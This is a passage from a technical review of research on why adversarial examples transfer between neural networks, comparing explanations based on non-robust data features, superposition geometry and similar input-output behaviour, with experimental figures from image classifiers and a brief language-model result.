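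Two controls support this interpretation. When the researchers scored the same network against the shifted labels, with "frog" as the correct answer for a dog, it was right only 16.2% of the time, so it had mostly not learned to link the visible animal to the shifted label. They also repeated the procedure using perturbations made on an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features. The new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which shows that the effect depends on what the perturbations contain and not on relabelling alone.

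The random version is weaker evidence because an attack towards "frog" can also make the image very slightly more frog-like in robust ways, and random labels leave nothing to counteract this. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images after training on the random version, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the next-class version. The 23.5% is a lower bound on the effect, since more complex robust features could leak too.

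In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version on five collections of medical images, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. The new networks scored well above chance on all five, with 59.24% on the tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on a two-class pneumonia task. Fragile but predictive patterns evidently occur beyond photographs of animals and vehicles, although here too some of the accuracy may come from leaked robust features.

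### From fragile features to transfer

This view predicts transfer without requiring anyone to inspect the networks' units. Suppose a faint texture is more common in photographs of frogs than in those of other animals. Two networks trained on separate samples of these photographs both learn to treat the texture as evidence for "frog". An attacker who alters a dog photograph to raise the first network's score for "frog" adds that texture, which also raises the second network's score for "frog". The view therefore predicts that the networks will agree on a particular wrong class, which would not happen if the attack merely damaged the image.

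The relabelling experiment shows that a new network can learn these patterns when almost nothing else predicts the labels. It doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary images already rely on them, which this explanation of transfer requires. To test the connection, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with their ResNet-50. They compared each architecture's accuracy on clean images with the rate at which the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool, and the relation held for targeted attacks. This is evidence that shared features predict transfer, the first of the four meanings of "explain" set out earlier. But it comes from only five architectures and one source model, and an architecture that closely resembles ResNet-50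 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

The view implies little about the networks' internals. It requires only that each network's output move towards "frog" when the frog texture appears. One network might detect the texture with a single neuron in an early layer and the other with hundreds of neurons in later layers, and their Jaccard similarity could be no higher than chance. The view is therefore also compatible with a result from Papernot and colleagues, who fooled a decision tree with examples made for a logistic regression, since both models can use the same pixel statistics.

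*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks made on ordinary models, some as simple as a linear classifier, and then tried on a quantum classifier with built-in rotational symmetry. The attacks transferred well, which the paper attributes at least in part to both kinds of model using averages over rings of the image. The researchers could name the shared statistic, which is rarely possible with ordinary image classifiers.

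### Objections from 2019 to 2023

Nakkiran showed that many adversarial examples don't fit the account. The construction starts with a network $f$ to attack and ten others, $f_i$, that differ from it only in their random starting weights. The attack then minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

where $t$ is the chosen wrong class and $y$ the true one. The first term makes the attacked network answer $t$, and the second keeps the other ten answering $y$. Nakkiran tried the results on a freshly trained network that had played no part in the attack, and also repeated the next-class relabelling experiment with them. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

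| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the chosen class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fresh network gives the chosen class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained network, accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network, accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The constructed examples fool their source network almost every time, but they hardly transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the new class. Nakkiran calls them bugs, meaning flaws in one trained network that reflect no property of the data. In the column for ordinary PGD, the retrained network learned more from the visible animals than from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with smaller perturbations of a different kind. How strongly a network relies on non-robust features seems to depend on the details of the attack.

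Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands very large perturbations. A ResNet-18 was still robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

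Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They see Nakkiran's result as support, because the examples that do not transfer are also the ones from which a new network can't learn. When they added Nakkiran's data to their plot of five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line. The objection therefore does little to weaken the view as an account of transfer. However, the added point is less independent evidence than it looks, because Nakkiran's attack builds examples that ten networks still assign to the true class. It is not surprising that an eleventh network does the same and learns little about the new class from them.

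Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the relabelling experiment merely distils the first network into the second, passing on its behaviour through the labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had this kind of copying in mind. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, the second can learn the association from mislabelled images, but the association helps on clean photographs only because real frogs often appear against green. The reply makes a convincing case that the patterns are useful, but it leaves open whether two networks that never exchange labels would learn the same ones. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some non-robust features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

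*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) questions the sharp division between robust and non-robust features. It suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, and are not separate statistical artefacts. To test this, the researchers used "robustified" images, a technique from the 2019 work. Each image starts as an unrelated photograph and is altered until its last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network match those of the original image. In principle, only that network's robust features still predict the label.

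Springer and colleagues took networks trained on next-class images, which should have learned only non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images. On nine-class ImageNet, the networks scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice chance, even though any robust features they had learned should have lowered their scores below chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored only 11.1% to 14.3%. Robust and non-robust features therefore seem to overlap, but the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak.

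In a second experiment, more directly relevant to transfer, Springer and colleagues built test images that preserved one network's features and measured how well a separately trained, ordinary ResNet-50 classified them. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the images preserved another ordinary network's features and 79.9% when they preserved a slightly robust network's features. Ordinary networks thus seem to share their fragile features only in part, and the researchers correctly predicted that attacks made using slightly robust networks would transfer better.

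In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help networks that are trained in other ways. Besides supervised training, they tried three methods that don't need labels: contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar activations; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They built one set of images containing the non-robust features of a supervised network and another containing robust features. They trained networks with each method on each set, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations to measure how much class information they contained. The score is this classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with natural images.

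On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every method, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised training and 0.141 under diffusion. Non-robust features taken from the other methods transferred no better. For example, those from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning and 18.7% under supervised training.

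Adversarial examples followed the same divisions. They transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised ResNet and a contrastive ResNet. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to how a network learns and don't capture anything real about the images.

Transfer only requires that the source and target networks both use these features, so it matters little whether the features count as real. The results fit the original account, because attacks failed to transfer where the networks had learned different fragile features. But they count against the idea that the data alone determine which features a network learns. The training method also matters, and in this experiment it mattered more than the architecture. The choice of attack may also explain part of the failure to transfer. When Li, Wang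 and colleagues attacked with the contrastive training objective, accuracy on the classification task fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version of that objective lowered it to 33.2%.

### Features and bugs in the same attack

By 2023, it was clear that some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns in the data, and that researchers could deliberately build others that do not. Nobody had measured how common each kind is in an ordinary attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measure this by scoring each example.

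They train four more networks with the same architecture, data and procedure as the attacked one, changing only the random starting weights, and average their outputs. Call this average $\tilde f$. If a perturbation changes a pattern that networks generally learn from the data, $\tilde f$ should change too. The score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}$$

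The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the average output on the original image and the average output on the adversarial one. This distance is zero when two lists of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. Suppose an attack makes the attacked network classify a truck as a car. A score near 1 means that the outputs of the other four networks change about as much as they would between a real truck and a real car. If the score is near 0, their outputs hardly change, and Crawford and colleagues call the example an adversarial bug.

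To check that the score is related to features, they repeated both earlier experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary relabelled examples reached 62.0% in the random version and 33.4% in the next-class version. Networks trained on examples built by Nakkiran's method, which score low by design, reached 11.3% and 7.8%. In a new second check, they altered both kinds of example with the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class 95.1% of the time, as one would expect if the perturbation had added a pattern that the network recognises under such changes. The low-scoring examples kept their wrong class 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct class 85.7% of the time.

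The main experiment ran targeted PGD with 100 steps against ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored only the successful examples. It covered three kinds of training, including sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The table gives the share of successful examples with a score below 0.10, the loosest of three cut-offs for counting an example as a bug.

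| Perturbation limit ε | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against a standard network, bugs made up most of the successful examples at the smallest perturbation limit and almost none at 8/255. With the strictest cut-off, 0.01, their share at 1/255 was 23.1%. A smaller network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, showed a similar pattern. With a cut-off of 0.10, the share of bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug often requires a smaller perturbation than a feature, and that gradient attacks tend to find features once the limit is large enough.

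SAM seems to protect against bugs while leaving the features as fragile as before, which suggests that the two weaknesses are partly separate. It raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs by more than half. But the smallest perturbation that changed the data features had an average length of 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Plots of the loss around individual examples are consistent with this separation, since the bugs lie in much sharper dips than the other examples.

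Crawford and colleagues also answer another argument by Li, Wang and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on robustified images produces a fairly robust network. Li, Wang and colleagues found that such a network kept only about 12% accuracy under stronger attacks, and they inferred that vulnerability must have some source besides the features in the data. Crawford and colleagues saw the same weakness, with 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. However, fewer than one in ten of the successful examples scored below 0.10, so bugs can't account for most of the gap. They attribute it to non-robust features that remain in the robustified images and that ordinary training picks up again. This fits the entanglement Springer and colleagues described.

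The score measures transfer to four sibling networks, so it would be circular to use it as evidence that high-scoring examples transfer because they use data features. The retraining and cropping checks are independent of the score, but they compared ordinary examples with ones built to score low. They did not test the low-scoring examples that arise naturally at small limits, and some of those may use shared features. If an image lies close to the class boundary in the attacked network, a slight push on a shared pattern could fool that network while barely changing the confident outputs of the other four. The 64.3% is therefore probably best taken as an upper estimate. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-using examples to lie on a continuous scale.

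The 2026 measurements add detail about perturbation size to the 2019 account. At the limits common in transfer research, 8/255 and above, nearly every successful attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network also changes the outputs of its siblings. Transfer between siblings is the easiest case, however. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that standard classifiers of different designs had almost no similarity in the input regions where small perturbations have the most effect, and that plain PGD transferred weakly between them. Both were higher among adversarially trained classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this to a shared reliance on meaningful parts of the image. A perturbation can thus exploit a pattern that every ResNet-50 learns from a dataset and still have little effect on a transformer trained on the same images.

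## The view that networks arrange their features in the same way

Two networks may learn the same features from the data and still react differently to the same perturbation, because they may arrange those features differently in their layers. When features have to share dimensions, changing one alters how strongly the network reads the others. Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks exploit these side effects, so they expect transfer to depend on the angles between features.

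### Superposition and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works best with sparse features, because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere with each other. Larger layers have far more room for it. A layer with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $n$.

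The disturbance comes from the way later layers read a feature. If feature $j$ has direction $v_j$ and activation $a_j$, the layer's activations are $h = \sum_j a_j v_j$. A later layer reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_i$:

$$v_i \cdot h = a_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which is zero only if all other active features are orthogonal to feature $i$ or their contributions cancel. A network can filter out small amounts of interference with a threshold, for example by using a unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 0.4.

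The threshold works for natural inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 other directions. An image that fully activates three of the others adds 0.3 to the feature's reading, which the threshold removes. An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.1 each adds 1.0, as much as the feature would add when fully present. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe this mechanism and argue that it compounds, because the false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with features in place of pixels. It is uncertain how much superposition ordinary classifiers contain, given the evidence that most neurons respond mainly to one feature.

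### How the arrangement determines the attack

Stevinson and colleagues built a classifier simple enough that they could calculate the best attack on it exactly. Each input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one for each class, and the true class is the one whose group has the largest sum. An encoder, the table of weights $W_e$, compresses the input $x$ into a middle layer $h = W_e x$. This layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, which forces the classes into superposition. A decoder then gives class $j$ the score $w_j \cdot h$. Adding up the groups again after an attack shows whether the true class has changed, which is hard to determine for photographs.

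An attacker who wants to move an input from class $j$ to class $k$ must raise the margin between the two scores, $(w_k - w_j) \cdot h$. A perturbation δ changes the middle layer by $W_e\delta$, so it changes the margin by

$$(w_k - w_j)^{\top} W_e\, \delta = \delta \cdot g, \qquad g = W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Among all perturbations of a given length, the one parallel to $g$ has the largest dot product with it. The best attack is therefore

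$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Entry $i$ of δ is proportional to $v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$, where $v_i$ is the direction along which the encoder represents input $i$. An input that belongs to a class other than $j$ or $k$ is therefore also perturbed whenever this dot product is nonzero. In the trained networks, the decoder was the transpose of the encoder, so $w_j$ is the direction of class $j$.

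The following illustration is not one of their experiments. Take four classes with one input each, and two dimensions. Network A places classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). For an attack from class 1 to class 2, $w_2 - w_1$ is (−1, 1), and its dot products with the four directions give

$$\delta = c\,(-1, +1, +1, -1)$$

This perturbation moves the middle layer by (−2c, 2c) and raises the margin by 4c. Half of the increase comes from lowering the evidence for class 1 and raising the evidence for class 2. The other half is interference from classes 3 and 4.

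Network B has the same four directions but with classes 3 and 4 swapped. The same δ now moves the middle layer by

$$c\left[-(1,0) + (0,1) + (0,-1) - (-1,0)\right] = (0, 0)$$

The interference cancels the genuine evidence exactly, and the attack does nothing. With $c = 0.1$ and a particular input, the numbers are:

| | Inputs for classes 1 to 4 | Network A, scores for 1 and 2 | Network B, scores for 1 and 2 |
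|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.4 |
| Altered | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.4 |

After the attack, class 1 still has the largest input, so the true class is still class 1, but network A now outputs class 2. Other attacks transfer better. For example, an attack from class 1 to class 3, made on network A, raises the margin in network B by half as much as in A.

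The two networks represent the same four features, so the Jaccard similarity of their feature sets would be 1. They also use the same four directions in the same plane. If the inputs vary independently and equally, their CKA is 0.5, so a measure of whole representations would detect part of the difference. The attack depends on which classes are represented in opposite directions. Rotating all the directions together by any angle would preserve every dot product and leave the best attack unchanged.

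If this view is right, shared features are not enough for transfer, which contradicts the third of the four claims set out at the start. The relevant overlap between two networks would be how closely their tables of dot products between features agree.

### The toy experiments and their replication

When Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on trained versions of the toy classifier, the attack's perturbations closely matched the optimum calculated from the formula. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random perturbations. On the largest network, attacks without direct access to the gradient matched the optimum less closely. One that estimates the gradient from small test changes reached 0.79, and a random search reached 0.55.

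Other researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and confirmed the match, with similarities of 1.00 at every size. They attribute the higher figures to running PGD past the first wrong answer, where the original experiments stopped. They also added a more demanding baseline, random perturbations that happen to cause a wrong answer. In the six-class network, these had a similarity of 0.64 to the optimum, because only a few directions in a plane lead out of a class. The baseline was 0.21 in the 90-class network, which therefore provides better evidence that PGD exploits interference.

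Both groups also varied how tightly the network must pack its classes. The table gives the percentage of inputs still classified correctly under attack.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
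| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Every column falls steadily, but some of the replication's numbers differ from the paper's by nearly 20 points. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think made their two-dimensional networks more robust. They also restarted each attack several times from random points, which the paper describes but its released code omits. Stevinson and colleagues' secondary claim, that wider layers are more robust at the same number of classes per dimension, held up less well. Among the replication's crowded networks, this was clearly true only at four classes per dimension.

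Stevinson and colleagues tested transfer under three conditions, varying the correlations in the data. They expected stronger correlations to lead separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features.

1. Uncorrelated: each class's inputs are active independently of the others.
2. Paired: classes come in pairs whose inputs switch on together.
3. Global: the classes form a circle, and classes near each other on it tend to be active together.

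The researchers trained ten networks in each condition from different random starting weights, which gives 45 pairs. For each network they listed the cosine similarity between every two classes, and they measured the geometric similarity of two networks as the correlation between their lists. With six classes in two dimensions, geometric similarity averaged 0.18 for uncorrelated data, 0.47 for paired and 0.92 for global. Average transfer rates rose in the same order, from 5% to 33% to 98%. An earlier, 2025 version of the paper used seven classes and 25 pairs per condition and reported transfer rates of 18%, 32% and 94%.

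The rise from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer is striking because all the networks in a condition learn the same task from the same kind of data. Even in the uncorrelated condition, where attacks rarely transfer, the networks represent the same classes. But changing the correlations changes the task as well as the geometry. When neighbouring classes are often active together, their sums are probably closer, so a less precise perturbation may be enough to flip the answer. Comparing pairs of networks within one condition would be a cleaner test, since some pairs trained on uncorrelated data must have ended up more alike than others by chance.

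Weak correlations also constrain large networks less. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, paired data gave a geometric similarity of 0.25, only slightly above the 0.17 for uncorrelated data, while global data still gave 0.80. Transfer through shared geometry therefore seems to require correlations that link many classes at once.

The replication found the same order for geometric similarity and for transfer, but with different magnitudes in the paired and global conditions. The replicators attributed these differences to parameter choices. In their 2025 version, Stevinson and colleagues had proposed that networks separate features that are often active together, so that they interfere less. When the replicators gradually increased the chance that paired classes would be active together, networks with enough room kept the partners nearly orthogonal. In the narrowest networks, however, the partners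 tilted towards each other until each pair had merged into roughly one direction, which this explanation does not predict.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why networks might arrange their features in the same way. They trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often occur together ended up close together, because interference between them helps. For example, when "December" is active, a slight rise in the reading of "Christmas" is useful. This clustering was strong when the middle layer was narrow. It weakened when the layer was wider, and returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

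The data still shape the arrangement in both cases, so the explanation of transfer still holds. But the same correlation can push two features together in one network and keep them apart in another, depending on width and weight decay. If this arrangement determines how well attacks transfer, they should transfer less well between networks that differ in these settings, even when the networks are trained on the same data.

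### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Nobody knows the full set of features in an ordinary image classifier, so Stevinson and colleagues forced a known set into superposition. They inserted a linear bottleneck layer of two to ten dimensions just before the output, which covered the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and trained the whole network with it in place. Most of the networks were vision transformers. They used the angles in the bottleneck to predict how strongly an attack should involve each class other than the true class and the target class, then correlated this prediction with the profile of the actual perturbation. The transformer results below are for a perturbation limit of 2/255.

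| Dimensions per class | Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Transformer, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The angles predict attacks well in the narrowest networks and poorly once each class can have its own dimension. The account implies this pattern, but the pattern also limits what the result can explain. A standard ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its output layer, so it can represent ten classes there without superposition. Any superposition that matters in such a network would involve finer features in earlier layers, which this experiment does not measure.

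The effect on robustness is harder to reconcile with the account. Under attack, the transformers classified 11.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 13.8% with a ten-dimensional one. Their accuracy on clean images was 57.6% and 89.1%, so the narrow network kept about 20% of its accuracy and the wide one about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack barely changed, and conclude that reduced capacity does not explain the vulnerability. But this result also fits poorly with their own explanation, since packing the classes five times as tightly made little difference to accuracy under attack. Most of the vulnerability in these networks probably arises before the bottleneck. The 2025 version had reported that robustness relative to clean accuracy fell as the bottleneck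 narrowed, in transformers whose other layers stayed frozen while the bottleneck was trained.

Transfer depends on whether separately trained networks arrange the classes alike. Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights arranged them in a consistent order and in similar clusters, with cats next to dogs. Stevinson and colleagues think this happens because the same pairs of classes are hard for each network to tell apart.

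The agreement disappeared when they started from a transformer already trained on about 14 million other images. After further training on CIFAR-10, it made almost no mistakes, and its bottleneck spaced the ten classes about equally, in an order that varied randomly between runs. The shared arrangement may therefore arise because networks confuse the same classes, which better classifiers do less often. Measuring transfer between these networks would be a good test of the theory, because a shared arrangement of classes could not explain attacks that still transferred.

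The 2026 version measures transfer only in the toy classifier, not on images. The 2025 version included an image test, in which attacks transferred more often between models trained with different random seeds as the bottleneck narrowed. But clean accuracy fell from 81% to 54% over the same range, so transfer may have increased partly because the targets were easier to fool. Stevinson and colleagues also gave the adversarial examples to the original transformers, which had no bottleneck. The class scores shifted in a similar pattern, but the shifts did not cause misclassifications.

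An exploratory appendix applies sparse autoencoders to a large pretrained vision transformer to study more realistic features. The Jaccard similarities it reports compare the features active in that one network before and after an image is attacked, so the appendix does not show whether two networks share features or arrange them in the same way.

### Superposition and adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis studied how superposition and robustness affect each other. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, and an attack is more successful the more it worsens the reconstruction. They changed the amount of superposition by varying how often the features were active. Features that were active less often led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, and for one type of attack the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about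 0.99. Vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, an early sign that it depends on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

Sparser data could affect robustness in other ways, though Gorton and Lewis argue that any such bias would work against their result. Their reverse experiment avoids much of this problem by keeping the sparsity fixed and training the networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. The hardened networks had fewer features per dimension, and those features interfered with each other about half as much, on average, as in ordinary networks. The hardened networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which again suggests that particular arrangements of features help.

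In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could change only robustness. They took networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder with a fixed number of active elements could reconstruct its activations. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, and say that they know of no other change that would produce it. However, the more robust networks may represent fewer features. This would usually reduce superposition in a layer of fixed width, but it would make reconstruction easier even in a layer with room for every feature.

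They also counted how many autoencoder elements each kind of image activated. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD examples activated an average of 351 elements, compared with 126 for clean images, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. But images from a one-step gradient attack activated only 128. Unless that attack fooled the network much less often, some attacks must succeed without activating many extra features.

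*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects these results to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to pack. In its experiments, the dropped features had caused more interference on average than the ones the network kept. If that holds in image classifiers, the two views partly describe the same attacks, because the fragile patterns in the data are also the ones that networks represent with the most interference.

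The evidence from adversarial training is mixed, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features differently and observed different trends. The survey also identifies a gap in the toy experiments. Their strongest control widens the middle layer until every class has its own dimension, which removes the interference but also adds capacity. It remains open whether anyone can reduce interference in a network of fixed width and make it more robust without harming its accuracy. In an experiment that comes close to answering this, reported in the 2025 version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay orthogonal to the rest during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. This shows that attacks follow the interference, but the experiment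 didn't measure whether the whole network became more robust.

Gorton and Lewis list transfer among six known properties of adversarial examples that they believe superposition can explain, but this is a conjecture because they ran no transfer experiment. Their closest evidence is that hardened and ordinary toy networks trained at the same sparsity had strikingly similar geometries, which suggests that the data influence the arrangement even when the training method changes. Their list also includes the result of the relabelling experiment. They suggest, again without testing it, that a new network can learn from adversarial perturbations because these contain interfering combinations of useful features.

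### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, and their 2025 version includes an example of vulnerability without it. They trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network solved the task with sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, which it represented in orthogonal directions, without superposition. PGD still fooled it by adding perturbations at exactly those frequencies. An attack built directly from the waves, without gradients, needed a perturbation only about 1.3 times as large as PGD's.

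Networks with different random starting weights often learn different frequencies, and none of these attacks transferred to networks whose frequencies differed. All of the networks solve the task by the same general method, so transfer here seems to depend on sharing the specific features, not on any arrangement in superposition. The attack creates artificial inputs by turning a whole number into a blend of many, so the result may not carry over to images.

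Stevinson and colleagues also caution that their evidence comes mainly from simplified networks with known features. In a full-size classifier, the features are unknown and interfere across many layers. The researchers expect the mechanism to vary with the type of attack and model.

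## The view that similar input-output behaviour is enough

On a third view, computing the same function is enough for adversarial examples to transfer between networks, even if the networks learn different features or arrange them differently. Gupta and colleagues proved this for a simple kind of network and used the result to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't.

### One function, two sets of internals

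Their network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ activations and $w$, the readout, is the list of weights that turns them into an output. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, meaning a linear mixing of the activations that another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, can undo. Now build a second network with

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

Its output is

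$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

This holds for every input, so $\tilde f(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$ for every perturbation δ, and every adversarial example transfers. The shuffled and rotated copies described earlier are special cases, but $Q$ can also stretch and mix the activations until no unit in one network resembles any unit in the other.

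The proof refutes the claim that transfer requires overlap if overlap means matching units, but not if it means shared features. A feature with direction $v$ in the first network has direction $Q^{-1}v$ in the second, and the same inputs activate it, so the two networks share every feature. Papernot and colleagues fooled a decision tree with examples made for a logistic regression, which is better evidence against the need for shared parts.

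### Attacks on the activations

Gupta and colleagues then considered an attacker who adds a perturbation δ directly to the activations rather than to the input. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot Q\delta$. The two changes are equal for every δ only if $Q^{\top}w = w$, that is, if $Q$ leaves the readout unchanged.

For an attack of limited length, the best δ is parallel to $w$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the share of its effect that survives in the second network is

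$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the readout and its rotated copy. For a random rotation, $R$ averages zero and its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 512 dimensions, the width of ResNet18's last hidden layer, that is 0.035. The attack therefore loses more than 96% of its strength on average, and half the time the remainder pushes the output the wrong way. Their bound on larger values implies that fewer than one random rotation in 10,000 would preserve even a fifth of the effect.

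To test this on real classifiers, the researchers used ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10. They looked for universal perturbations, which are single changes that work on many images. Pixel perturbations found on one network fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Hidden-layer perturbations could fool the network they were found on just as well, but they failed on the others at every layer tested, even though all ten had the same architecture. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, reports the same failure for ImageNet classifiers.

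The failure does not show that the networks have different features, because a hidden-layer attack would also fail on a copy of the source network with its hidden units shuffled, which has the same features. A fairer test would first find the best linear map from one network's activations to the other's and send the perturbation through it. The later version reports that aligning the activations restores transfer, but this result is for language models and models that combine images with text, not for image classifiers.

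The original paper reports a related result for 13 versions of one language model, Llama 3 3B, saved at different points during further training on three sets of text. Attacks on the input vectors that represent words transferred well between these versions, but almost always failed to transfer between language models from different companies. The average cosine similarity of the activations was above 0.9 for the related versions and below 0.05 for the independent models. CKA separated the two groups less well, since it was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA is unaffected by the rotations that make an attack on the activations fail, and using only 100 texts may also have inflated it.

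### Input gradients and the size of the transferred effect

Separately trained classifiers never compute exactly the same function, so the view needs a way to say how similar two functions must be. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived one by treating the loss as approximately linear near the image. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the input gradients of the source and target models' losses. The strongest attack of length ε on the source follows its gradient:

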